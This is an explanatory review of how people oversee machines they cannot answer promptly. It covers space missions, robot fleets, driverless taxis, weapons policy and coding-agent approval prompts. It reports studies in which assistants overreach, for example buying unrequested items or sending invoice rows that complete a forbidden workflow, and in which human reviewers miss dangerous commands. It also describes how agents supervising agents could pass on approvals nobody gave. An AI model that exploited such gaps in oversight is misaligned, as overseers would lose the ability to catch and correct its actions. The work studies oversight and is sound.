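Delay had little effect on how much routine work people finished. The NEEMO 14 crew carried out more than 340 tasks, and Rader and colleagues report little detectable difference between the delayed and undelayed halves in the number of tasks completed or the time they took. In the 2012 tests, crews completed about one task fewer with a 300-second delay than with a 50-second delay.

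Frank and colleagues do not find this reassuring. Participants rated the simulation's realism at 3.1 out of 5 and had attention to spare, so they could probably make up for the delay by trying harder. A real spacecraft is more complicated, and its crew might have no attention to spare in an emergency.

Communication between the crew and the ground broke down significantly in both of NEEMO 16's simulated emergencies. In a HERA experiment that Karasinski and colleagues summarise, participants had to pass messages through a network of people. The share of messages that reached their destination fell from four in five with no communication delay to one in five with a delay of 180 seconds.

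In a 2014 laboratory experiment by Ute Fischer and Kathleen Mosier, teams took longer to repair system failures when communication was delayed, mainly when they communicated by voice. But the data suggested that teams without a delay may have been more likely to make the wrong repair. Karasinski and colleagues do not explain why. Perhaps people who cannot get a quick reply think harder before they act, in which case measuring only speed would exaggerate the harm from delay.

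The most realistic setting was the International Space Station. In *Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station* (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016), experts chose ten tasks that varied in importance and novelty, and astronauts and mission-control staff filled in a questionnaire after each one. According to Karasinski and colleagues, participants reported significantly lower crew well-being and poorer communication on the delayed tasks, and associated the delay with stress and frustration.

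The experiment could not be very severe, because it took place on a working space station. The delay applied to voice, text and video but not to the station's technical data, so mission control could still monitor the equipment. Weekly cleaning was the only job the crew did both with and without delay, so some of the difference may come from the tasks themselves. Delay should matter most in tasks that need frequent contact with the ground and in complex and time-critical ones, and in interviews afterwards the three astronauts asked for future studies to include more of these.

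### Tools and training that help

Frank and colleagues also tested whether better tools could reduce the effects of delay. In the basic condition, crews and controllers could communicate only by voice, and their procedures were static documents. In the improved condition, they also had text messages, an electronic procedure that showed both sides which step the crew had reached, and software that diagnosed faults in the electrical system and recommended what to do.

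When the delay increased from 50 to 300 seconds, the crews' average workload rating rose from 3.25 to 4.1 on a ten-point scale with the basic tools, but did not rise with the improved ones. Crews and controllers also found it easier to coordinate with the improved tools, and they spent less time talking. Participants said this was partly because they could reread a text message instead of asking for a repeat that would take ten minutes to arrive.

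However, each crew always worked in the basic condition first and later repeated the same combinations of delay and scenario with the improved tools, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Because Frank and colleagues tested all the tools together, their results also don't show which tool helped most.

Training also seems to help. Mosier and Fischer (2023) taught crews rules for communicating across a delay. Trained crews rated their exchanges with mission control as about equally effective on days with and without a delay, while untrained crews gave much lower ratings on delayed days. These are self-ratings, so they may not reflect how well the crews actually communicated.

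*NASA-backed study reveals key to teamwork under pressure* (Tekip, 2026), a university news article, describes a more recent study of why delay disrupts teams. Dorothy Carter, who studies teams at Michigan State University, led the work. Volunteers in the HERA habitat worked under varying delays with participants at the university who played mission control. Carter's team then used a computer model to simulate a larger sample. They concluded that delay harms performance mainly by disrupting collective attention, in which people in different teams focus on the same problem at the same time.

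This explanation fits the 2012 tests, in which some crew members moved on to another task while they waited for an answer, then had to remember what they had asked when it arrived. But Carter's team used simulated data to extend the sample, so the strength of their conclusion depends partly on the model's assumptions. The article gives neither the number of volunteers nor the size of the effect.

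### Mission control's side

On today's missions, most of the expertise is on the ground. Parisi and colleagues count more than 80 people who are ready to detect and solve problems during a typical day on the Space Station. Even a short delay weakens this arrangement. Rader and colleagues recount that on the Apollo missions, a one-way delay of 1.25 seconds was too long for controllers to prevent fast-moving problems. During Apollo 16, controllers saw through the lunar rover's camera that the astronaut John Young was about to tear out an experiment's cable, but they had no time to warn him.

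In *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*, NASA researchers examined how real faults from Apollo and the Space Station would have unfolded with a communication delay. They concluded that delays of seconds to a minute already make it harder for the ground to guide a crew and catch fast-developing problems, and that with Mars-like delays the crew has to make all time-critical decisions itself. The analysis relies on reconstructed scenarios rather than experiments.

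Better tools eased the workload of crews more than that of controllers. In the 2012 tests, controllers' workload tended to be higher with the longer delay whichever tools they had, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Some controllers said that being able to follow every step of a procedure gave them more to watch. An overseer has to understand what the other side is doing, so more information can mean more work.

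Controllers can also lose influence. Grace's 2023 master's thesis, *Investigating the Impact of Communication Delay on Mission Control*, examined data from the Space Station and simulated missions. With delay, mission control had difficulty understanding what crews needed and supported them less consistently, and the crews came to rely on it less. If crews also share less information with mission control as a result, its advice will probably get even worse, though the studies do not establish that this cycle occurs.

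A shorter delay can be harder to work with than a longer one. Karasinski and colleagues describe the BASALT trials, in which people practised exploring Mars on volcanic terrain while scientists advised them from a distance. With a five-minute delay, the scientists rushed their decisions because they still hoped to influence what the explorers did before they moved on. With a longer delay, the scientists accepted that they could not do this and worked more calmly. An overseer who can only just intervene in time may therefore be under more pressure than one who no longer tries to.

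### Delay and independence usually arrive together

When mission planners add a communication delay, they usually also give the crew more freedom, because the crew can no longer ask permission for everything. This makes it hard to tell which change caused a result. In the 105-day Mars-500 trial, crew members reported better moods and more self-direction when they had more autonomy, but they were also working with a delay. Karasinski and colleagues note that nobody can separate the effects of autonomy and delay in that trial.

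In the Space Station results, by contrast, well-being fell with delay. Perhaps people like the independence and dislike the delay, and which effect is stronger depends on the mission. Testing this would take four conditions: low or high autonomy, each with and without a delay. The distinction matters more for AI agents than for a Mars crew, which will have both independence and delay. An agent's owner can grant it more independence without adding any delay, or leave it waiting all night for approval.

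The NASA reviews identify other gaps. Of the 32 results that Parisi and colleagues analysed, only one involved a delay in the range expected for the Moon. The four papers on problem-solving under Mars-like delays all used five minutes each way, so none tested the 22-minute maximum. Karasinski and colleagues, who used a later and slightly different selection of papers, found 15 spaceflight studies focused on the effects of delay, only four of which tested ways to reduce those effects. They call for direct comparisons of different delays, including no delay, and for experiments that isolate delay from other factors.

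### Onboard assistants under delay

Almost all of these studies tested what happens when mission control delegates to trained people. An astronaut has practised with the controllers for years, knows what the mission is for and will die if the life-support system fails, so mission control can reasonably expect them to notice when an instruction makes no sense. A crew's ability to cope with 20 minutes of silence is therefore weak evidence that an AI agent would cope too.

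The fault-diagnosis software in the 2012 tests comes closest to an onboard assistant. One crew member said the software had named the right procedure, and the ground had confirmed it only after the crew had finished. A controller said there was "little need for us to do anything other than concur". Both comments were meant as praise, but they also describe a check that came too late to prevent a mistake, by controllers who had little reason to look for evidence of their own.

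This is not evidence of overtrust. The planned failures were in the habitat's equipment, not in the software, so people had no planned opportunity to catch a bad diagnosis. Frank and colleagues asked about workload and coordination, but they did not measure trust in the software or count errors that people missed.

None of the space studies described here combined a delay with an AI assistant or autonomous robot and measured whether people trusted it too much or missed its failures. Other studies may have done so, since both NASA reviews left out remote robotics. Smith and colleagues cite experiments in which deliberately lowering a system's autonomy improved people's situation awareness, in space settings and in others with long delays. That is relevant to overtrust, but people with better situation awareness may still miss a system's mistakes.

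The life-support simulation that Reichenbach and colleagues used, in which the aid gives a planned wrong diagnosis, could fill part of this gap. Researchers could add an expert on the ground, with a five-minute communication delay, who receives both the diagnosis and the readings behind it. They could then see whether participants wait for the expert before confirming a repair, and whether the expert checks the readings or simply agrees with the aid.

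## What a machine should do when no overseer can answer

An overseer may answer a machine too late because messages take a long time to travel, as they do between Earth and Mars, or because other machines are ahead in the queue, which can happen even when the overseer is in the same building. In the early 2000s, researchers at Brigham Young University worked out how many robots one person can look after before the queue makes answers come too late.

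### How many machines one person can serve

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot crossing a field of trees and rocks to reach a target. The user gives it a compass direction, and it travels until it meets an obstacle, where it stops and waits. The longer the user ignores it, the more likely it is to be standing still, so its average effectiveness over many trips falls with time. They call this decline a neglect curve. Neglect time is how long the user can ignore the robot before the curve drops below the lowest performance they will accept, so it depends on the user's standards and the number of obstacles as well as on the robot.

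The other quantity is interaction time, the average time a person needs to bring a machine back to full performance. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, combine the two to estimate fan-out, the largest number of identical, independent machines that one person can manage:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

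Dividing neglect time by visit time gives the number of other machines the person can visit before the first one needs attention again, and adding 1 counts the first machine. With a neglect time of 25 minutes and five-minute visits, fan-out is 25/5 + 1 = 6, as in the earlier example. Either halving the visit time or doubling the neglect time would raise fan-out to 11.

When machines differ, Crandall and colleagues check whether each can be left alone long enough for the person to visit all the others. Suppose a developer has three agents that each need five minutes per visit. Two can run alone for an hour, but the third can run alone for only eight minutes. The team fails the test because visiting the other two takes ten minutes. The developer could still manage by returning to the third agent between visits to the other two, and all the visits together would take a little over half her time.

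Both parts of the formula tend to make the machines look better than they are. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first measured neglect time by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing how long it made progress. The result was consistently too high, since real users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end and often gave it short, easy goals because they didn't trust it with longer ones.

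Interaction time also grows with the number of machines. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two steps take longer with more robots. If each additional machine adds 30 seconds to every visit in the example above, the person can manage four machines instead of six.

A machine also loses time while it waits for the operator. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added these waits to a simulation of one operator with several identical drones. The predicted number of drones the operator could control fell by up to 67 per cent, which would reduce six to two. The largest source of waiting was the operator's loss of situation awareness. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator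 dealt only with exceptions, capacity fell by 36 per cent. These are predictions from a model, but they suggest that the simple formula gives an upper limit on capacity.

For AI agents, the hardest part is knowing when neglect time has run out. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can approach its target quickly while driving into a dead end, so its progress looks good even though it will have to turn back. Likewise, a coding agent that has misunderstood a billing rule can complete one task after another. Its owner would measure a much longer neglect time by counting finished tasks than by counting correct invoices.

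Some developers use agents to help monitor other agents. One developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how people supervise coding agents, assigned agents to notice when another agent was stuck and help it. This saves the person the first part of interaction time, which is choosing where to look, but an agent that is confidently doing the wrong thing may not look stuck. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "oversight saturation" to mean the point at which agents act faster than people can review their actions, and warns that it can begin long before anything visibly fails.

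### When all the machines ask at once

The fan-out formula assumes that machines need help independently of each other. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses and traffic lights went dark across San Francisco, so many of Waymo's driverless taxis there needed help for the same reason. Fortune (2025) described videos of Waymo cars stopped at dead traffic lights, some in the middle of the intersection, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

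According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. The outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, which created a backlog, and the late responses sometimes added to the congestion.

Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose ten people answer requests and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 1,200 an hour. On a normal day the cars send 300 an hour, and the staff are idle three-quarters of the time. If a power cut raises the number to 1,800, the queue grows by 600 an hour, and a car that sends a request at the end of the first hour waits half an hour. Even though the staff are at their desks and the link works, the cars at the back of the queue are out of contact in the sense used here,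 because no answer can reach them before they need to move.

Waymo did not publish the number of requests, the number of staff or the length of the delays, so it is impossible to tell how many of the stopped cars in the videos were waiting for an answer.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and says they worked well in smaller outages. After the December outage, it announced that it would give the cars more information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported the plan three days after the outage. Waymo's list of immediate steps did not include more staff to answer requests.

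On the ten-level scale, Waymo moved some decisions from level 5, where the car waits for a person's approval, to level 7, where it goes ahead without waiting. Whether this makes the cars less safe depends on how often the person's answer differed from what the car would have done anyway. If staff almost always said yes, the requests mostly caused delay, but if they regularly stopped a car from pulling out in front of someone, the new software has to be good enough to replace them. It isn't clear from Waymo's account which was the case.

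The company also suspended the service and ordered its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. An order to the whole fleet takes a person about as long for 500 cars as for five, so it still works when people can't answer each car separately. The owner of several agents can similarly prepare a single command that makes them all finish their current step and stop.

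### How often to check

When a machine doesn't ask for help, its overseer has to decide how often to look. Checking costs time, but a machine that has gone wrong does more damage the longer nobody notices. A simple model balances the two costs. It uses these quantities, two of whose letters had other meanings in the earlier formulas:

- *T* is the number of hours between checks.
- *c* is the time one check takes.
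- *r* is how often serious deviations arise, per hour.
- *h* is the harm that an unnoticed deviation does per hour.
- *p* is the chance that a check catches a deviation that is there.

Checks cost *c*/*T* per hour. A deviation starts, on average, halfway between two checks, so the next check comes *T*/2 hours later. If each check catches it with probability *p*, it takes an average of 1/*p* checks to find it, which is 1/*p* − 1 more than the first. The deviation therefore lasts

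*T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

hours on average. Multiplying this by *r* and *h* gives the harm per hour, and the total cost per hour is

*c*/*T* + *r*·*h*·*T*(1/*p* − 1/2).

The first term falls as *T* grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the interval at which the total is smallest:

*T* = √(*c* / (*r*·*h*·(1/*p* − 1/2))).

Suppose a check takes five minutes, a serious deviation occurs once every 200 hours, and each hour it goes unnoticed adds an hour of rework. These figures are invented, as is the 0.4 for a weak check.

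| | Perfect checks (*p* = 1) | Weak checks (*p* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval | 5.8 h | 2.9 h |
| Average time until discovery | 2.9 h | 5.8 h |
| Cost per hour at the best interval | 1.7 min | 3.5 min |
| Cost per hour if she checks every 8 h | 1.8 min | 5.4 min |

Someone whose checks are weak should check twice as often, and will still take twice as long to find a problem. The last row shows how much time the developer loses by sleeping through the night instead of getting up to check. If her checks are perfect, she loses less than a minute over eight hours, so she has no reason to set an alarm. If they are weak, she loses about 16 minutes, and improving the checks might help more than getting up to do one.

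Among other simplifications that affect its answer, the model assumes that each check is an independent chance to catch the problem. But a person who misreads a change once will probably misread it again. Deviations then last much longer than the formula predicts, and more frequent checks by the same person help less. Having someone else check, or using a different test, comes closer to the independence the model assumes.

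It also assumes that harm grows at a constant rate. An agent that builds new work on top of a mistake may do more damage in the fifth hour than in the first, which calls for shorter intervals. A longer interval also leaves more to read at each check, but if the reading grows in proportion, the reading time per hour stays the same and so does the best interval.

Irreversible actions don't fit the model. Suppose that once every 200 hours the agent deletes records that take 100 hours to re-create. The average loss is 30 minutes for every hour the agent runs, whether the developer checks every ten minutes or once a week, because all the harm happens at the moment of deletion. Requiring her permission beforehand would help even if she were a poor reviewer. If she stopped only 40 per cent of the bad deletions, the average loss would fall to 18 minutes.

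Better still, she could make the action reversible. If the agent moves records to a holding folder that a separate program empties after 30 days, she has a month to notice a wrong deletion. Messages to customers are harder to reverse, since nobody can recall an email once the customer has read it, but the agent can save them as drafts instead of sending them.

### What counts as a safe state

An agent that needs permission when no overseer is available has to do something while it waits. Engineers in other fields have dealt with this by deciding in advance what a machine may do alone and what state it should end up in. Their solutions differ mostly because only some machines can stop safely.

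| Machine | What people authorise beforehand | Is there a safe state? |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | Switching off equipment, turning towards the Sun, waiting for orders | Usually, but not during a landing or when entering orbit |
| Drone | A route home, a place to circle, a place to land | Only on the ground |
| Weapon | Targets or types of target, an area, a time limit | Ending the attack, unless someone depends on the weapon for defence |
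| Ship | Operating limits and what to do outside them | Depends on the water, the weather and nearby ships |
| Driverless taxi | Crossing dark signals, pulling over | Parked at the kerb, but not stopped in an intersection |
| Coding agent | Files it may change, commands it may run | Usually, if it can save its work and stop |

Waiting for instructions can be a sensible fallback at one point in a mission and useless at another. A spacecraft in safe mode switches off whatever it doesn't need, turns its solar panels to the Sun and waits for instructions from Earth. In July 2015, NASA's New Horizons probe went into safe mode ten days before it was due to fly past Pluto. Each exchange of messages took about nine hours, but engineers had time to restore normal operation. For the days around the flyby, they had arranged for the probe to recover from a fault and carry on with its programme. It would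 pass Pluto only once, after a journey of more than nine years, and would have missed its observations if it had waited for instructions.

A drone that loses its radio link has less time than a probe in open space, because its battery or fuel is running out. It typically follows a plan that its operator set before the flight, such as returning to the take-off point or circling while it tries to reconnect. Air traffic controllers also know from the plan where the drone will go. The plan can still fail if conditions change after take-off, for example if the drone took off from a boat that has since moved.

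If its overseer cannot answer, a machine may be able to turn to another person before resorting to a fallback state. In *Control Authority Network Analysis Applied to Lunar Outpost Deployment*, Alemany, Morse and Easter (2007) argue that every spacecraft function needs a main decision-maker and at least one backup, with more than one communication path between them. In their model, the best choice of decision-maker depends on how much time is available, because a slower arrangement may be more likely to reach the right answer eventually but miss the deadline. The model's numbers are the researchers' own estimates, so it illustrates the method better than it measures any real team.

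Stopping can be dangerous at sea. A ship that loses its link to its overseer and stops in a busy channel may drift into other traffic, and it cannot anchor in very deep water. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, planned to adopt a code for autonomous ships in 2026. Drafts of the code used the term "fallback state" for a pre-planned condition that a ship enters when it can no longer stay within its operating limits.

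Warships are a harder case than cars. Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, note that a car nearing the end of the stretch of road it can handle may pull over if its driver isn't ready. A warship may need its crew to take over at short notice because an enemy has just damaged it, and it can't pull over during a battle. They therefore advise designers to avoid, where possible, systems that run by themselves most of the time but still need a person in an emergency. They argue from design experience and report no experiment, but their advice fits Bainbridge's point that the person gets the task when it is hardest.

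### Limits that still hold when the link fails

Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that a person has selected. From 2012, a US Department of Defense rule barred such weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets by themselves if their communications link failed or weakened.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 policy, no longer has this clause. Part of the rule survives in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which still requires a person to select the targets. The directive also requires both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons to complete an attack within a time, an area and other limits that match the commander's intentions. If a weapon can't do this, it must end the attack or get more input from its operator before continuing.

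When the link is down, only the first option is left. But a fully autonomous weapon can, by definition, select and engage targets without further input once someone has activated it, so losing contact doesn't withdraw its permission to act within its limits. Commanders therefore have to set those limits carefully enough to cover a period when they cannot correct anything. Senior officials must approve most such weapons twice, before development and before use.

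The directive lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure. It also states that reducing failures to an acceptable level doesn't mean minimizing risk by never engaging targets. If a weapon always stopped when it lost contact, an enemy could easily disable it by jamming its communications, so the department has a reason to avoid such a rule. This reason doesn't apply to most AI agents, because their owners lose some working time if an agent stops but are unlikely to face an opponent who wants to stop it.

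These rules may already have changed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envision systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the story, reports that a presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days, ending in September, to update its policy on autonomous weapons.

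### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document describing how their models should behave, and both documents deal with long tasks.

The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec requires an agreed "scope of autonomy" that covers which subgoals the model may pursue, which tools it may use, what side effects are acceptable and when it has to pause for approval. People can state the scope explicitly, or the model can infer it from context, but a person should confirm it when the stakes are high. Every scope also needs a shutdown timer, a time or condition after which the model must stop unless an authorised person renews its permission.

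If the developer falls ill and nobody checks her agent for a week, the timer runs out and the agent has to stop. The time limit on a weapon's attack works similarly. But a timer limits only how long an agent works, and an agent that takes an action every ten seconds can take 360 in an hour, so it also needs limits on its actions.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models acknowledges that stopping for human input can waste a lot of time. It asks Claude to look for ways around this, such as finding a way to put the question to a person, making choices that are clear and easy to reverse, and doing other useful work in the meantime. It also asks for special caution before destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the time.

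The constitution also says that if Claude notices that no human knows a process is still running, it may bring the work to an orderly close or seek someone's attention before continuing. Unlike a timer, this safeguard works only if the model notices. If another AI agent passes on an approval that it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, which it may need to verify. Otherwise, when developers have agents supervise other agents, a supervising agent could end up granting permissions that its absent owner never gave.

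An owner could combine the two approaches by letting the agent work around unanswered questions, as Anthropic describes, within a scope that expires at nine in the morning. However, both documents describe only what the developers want, and how often agents actually stop to ask has to be measured. A model can also misjudge which actions are destructive. Denying the agent's account permission to delete customer records protects them even when the model's judgement is wrong.

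### Whether to stop or carry on

Suppose the billing agent reaches its question about rounding at three in the morning. It can stop until the developer wakes up, or guess and continue. If stopping costs her *w* hours, the guess has a chance *q* of being wrong, and a wrong guess costs *L* hours to put right, continuing is cheaper on average when

*q* × *L* < *w*.

Suppose an agent can either guess what its absent overseer wants or wait for her answer. Waiting would lose her one hour, because the work wouldn't be ready when she needs it, and the guess has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If she can correct a wrong guess in two hours, the expected loss from guessing is 0.4 hours, so the agent should continue and mark what it assumed. If the guess determines what 10,000 customers pay, and a mistake would take 100 hours to put right, the expected loss is 20 hours, so the agent should wait.

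The weak point is *q*, because the agent estimates it. If the agent has misread the company's rule, the misreading will also make it too confident. The developer can judge *L* much better, and before she goes to bed she can list the actions that would be hard to undo. She can then require the agent to wait before taking any action on the list, however sure it is.

Each additional guess also makes an error more likely. If the agent makes five independent guesses in one night and each is 80 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is only about one in three. Later work may depend on several of them, so the developer might let the agent continue past two unanswered questions but not past five. She could also tell it to move to a task that doesn't depend on the answer, or to prepare both versions of the invoice code, which takes some extra computing time but lets her choose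 in the morning.

Stopping can do harm when an agent is partway through a task. If it stops halfway through moving records from one database to another, it may leave some customers in both and others in neither. The agent should finish the step or undo it before waiting, and its owner has to decide beforehand which it should try first.

The inequality also counts only the developer's own time. When a Waymo car waited at a dark intersection, much of the delay fell on the drivers behind it, who had no part in deciding that the car should ask. An owner who sets the rules for an unattended machine can easily overlook burdens like these, because the people who bear them don't receive the machine's report.

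## Approving and interrupting AI agents while they work

Rules written in advance determine whether an agent may take some actions, and the agent can ask about the rest while someone is at the screen. Coding agents ask through approval prompts, which can interrupt a developer hundreds of times a day. Each prompt is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the agent proposes a command and waits for approval. The prompts protect the developer only if she notices the commands she should reject.

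### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how often people notice a dangerous command in an approval prompt. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

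Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, a setting in its coding agent Claude Code in which a separate AI model checks actions so that a person doesn't have to approve each one. Auto mode blocked 937 commands (89 per cent) and did equally well throughout a session. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. The other two figures in the table follow by subtraction.

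| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused 14.6 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2 per cent of those it allowed. The commands it allowed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too, although six refusals are too few to be sure. If equally attentive people had reviewed everything auto mode allowed, they would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

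These results resemble the classic findings on complacency. Like the people who missed failures in the 1993 flight simulation, Anthropic's testers had other work to do and had seen the machine behave steadily. Their 86 per cent failure rate is close to that of Bahner's warned students, 80 per cent of whom missed their first silent failure. The decline over a session also fits the idea that each uneventful check makes the next one seem less worthwhile, although Reichenbach and her co-authors had looked for this effect and not found it.

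Anthropic's result is worse than the older ones in one respect. The testers only had to read the prompt in front of them, whereas the students had to open several displays to find out that a diagnosis was wrong.

The experiment may also exaggerate how careless developers are, because the testers weren't working on their own projects. They may have felt that little was at stake if a command deleted files in a temporary test environment, and might have read more carefully if their customer records had been on the machine. Each tester also saw only one dangerous prompt, so the experiment can't show whether people improve after a mistake, as the warned students in Bahner's study did.

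Anthropic ran the experiment to decide whether auto mode should become the default, and published the result when it announced the change. The company doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for example by clicking faster throughout. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in these sessions, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent. The software developer Simon Willison accepted that confirmation fatigue is real, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) he pointed out that auto mode still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

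People did much better in a smaller experiment with no connection to an AI developer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these overreaching actions.

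Dangerous prompts were far rarer in Anthropic's experiment than in Yan's, which may explain much of the gap, since people who expect trouble in two prompts out of five have a reason to read them all. But Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, and the sessions took only about 11 minutes. Some of the seven actions were also more objectionable than others. Of the 34 people who approved every action themselves, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. To isolate the effect of rarity, an experiment would have to keep the prompts the same and vary only how many are dangerous.

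### Commands and plans

Anthropic found that, in everyday use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents before starting work.

Approval rates alone can't establish that people think about plans but approve commands without thinking. If three commands in 100 were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 97. Plans may need changing more often, and developers may reject one only because they want a different approach. The experiment with the dangerous command is better evidence of careless approval because the right answer was known.

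Still, there are good reasons to expect developers to make better decisions about plans than about individual commands. A developer reviews a plan once, while she is thinking about the task, and it describes a result she will have to live with, whereas a command interrupts her while she is doing something else and may not show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports analysed in the paper. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information (some reports involved both).

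Developers already focus on planning when they work with coding agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which people made about 70 per cent of the decisions on what to do but only 20 per cent of those on how to do it. These percentages are approximate because an AI model classified the decisions. On average, Claude took about ten actions per user message.

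Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who weren't, by 70 to 43 per cent. The survey relied on people's own accounts of their habits. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and answer more prompts, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents.

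A prompt can also explain more about the action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies individual invoice rows into a file and later asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks innocent, so the prompt gives the user no reason to refuse. In their study, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, with one of four types of prompt.

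| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last two prompts contained the same facts, but the final one connected them, for example by stating that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. This may have helped, though the uncertainty range for the difference includes no effect. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which took them longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes, compared with 27 minutes for the short descriptions. Few developers would read that carefully all day, so better prompts probably also need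 to appear less often.

The evidence suggests that what people have to decide, and what they can see when deciding, matter at least as much as their diligence. None of these studies tested this directly by showing people the same dangerous step once as a command and once as part of a plan. An agent may also depart from a plan after someone approves it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do.

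### Why the flagged sessions are not a fair comparison

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

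These users chose for themselves between manual approval and auto mode. Developers may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic recommends for important changes to live systems. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if people and auto mode were equally good at preventing it.

Comparing only flagged sessions can also mislead, because the safety systems may flag a larger share of sessions in one mode than in the other. Suppose, using invented counts, that there were 10,000 sessions in each mode and serious harm occurred in 20 of each. If the safety systems flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent. Auto mode would look more than twice as safe although the true rates were identical. The bias could equally run the other way, and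 nobody can tell whether the comparison is biased, or in which direction, without knowing what share of all sessions was flagged in each mode.

A fair test would randomly assign new accounts to start in one mode or the other and count harm across all their sessions, including those nobody flagged. Some users would switch modes, but comparing the groups as originally assigned would still avoid the bias from cautious people choosing manual approval.

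### What experienced users do differently

Before auto mode became the default, users had to choose to stop approving actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of their sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among those with around 750 sessions.

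Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.

The agent also stopped on its own. On complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. In about a third of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it asked for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

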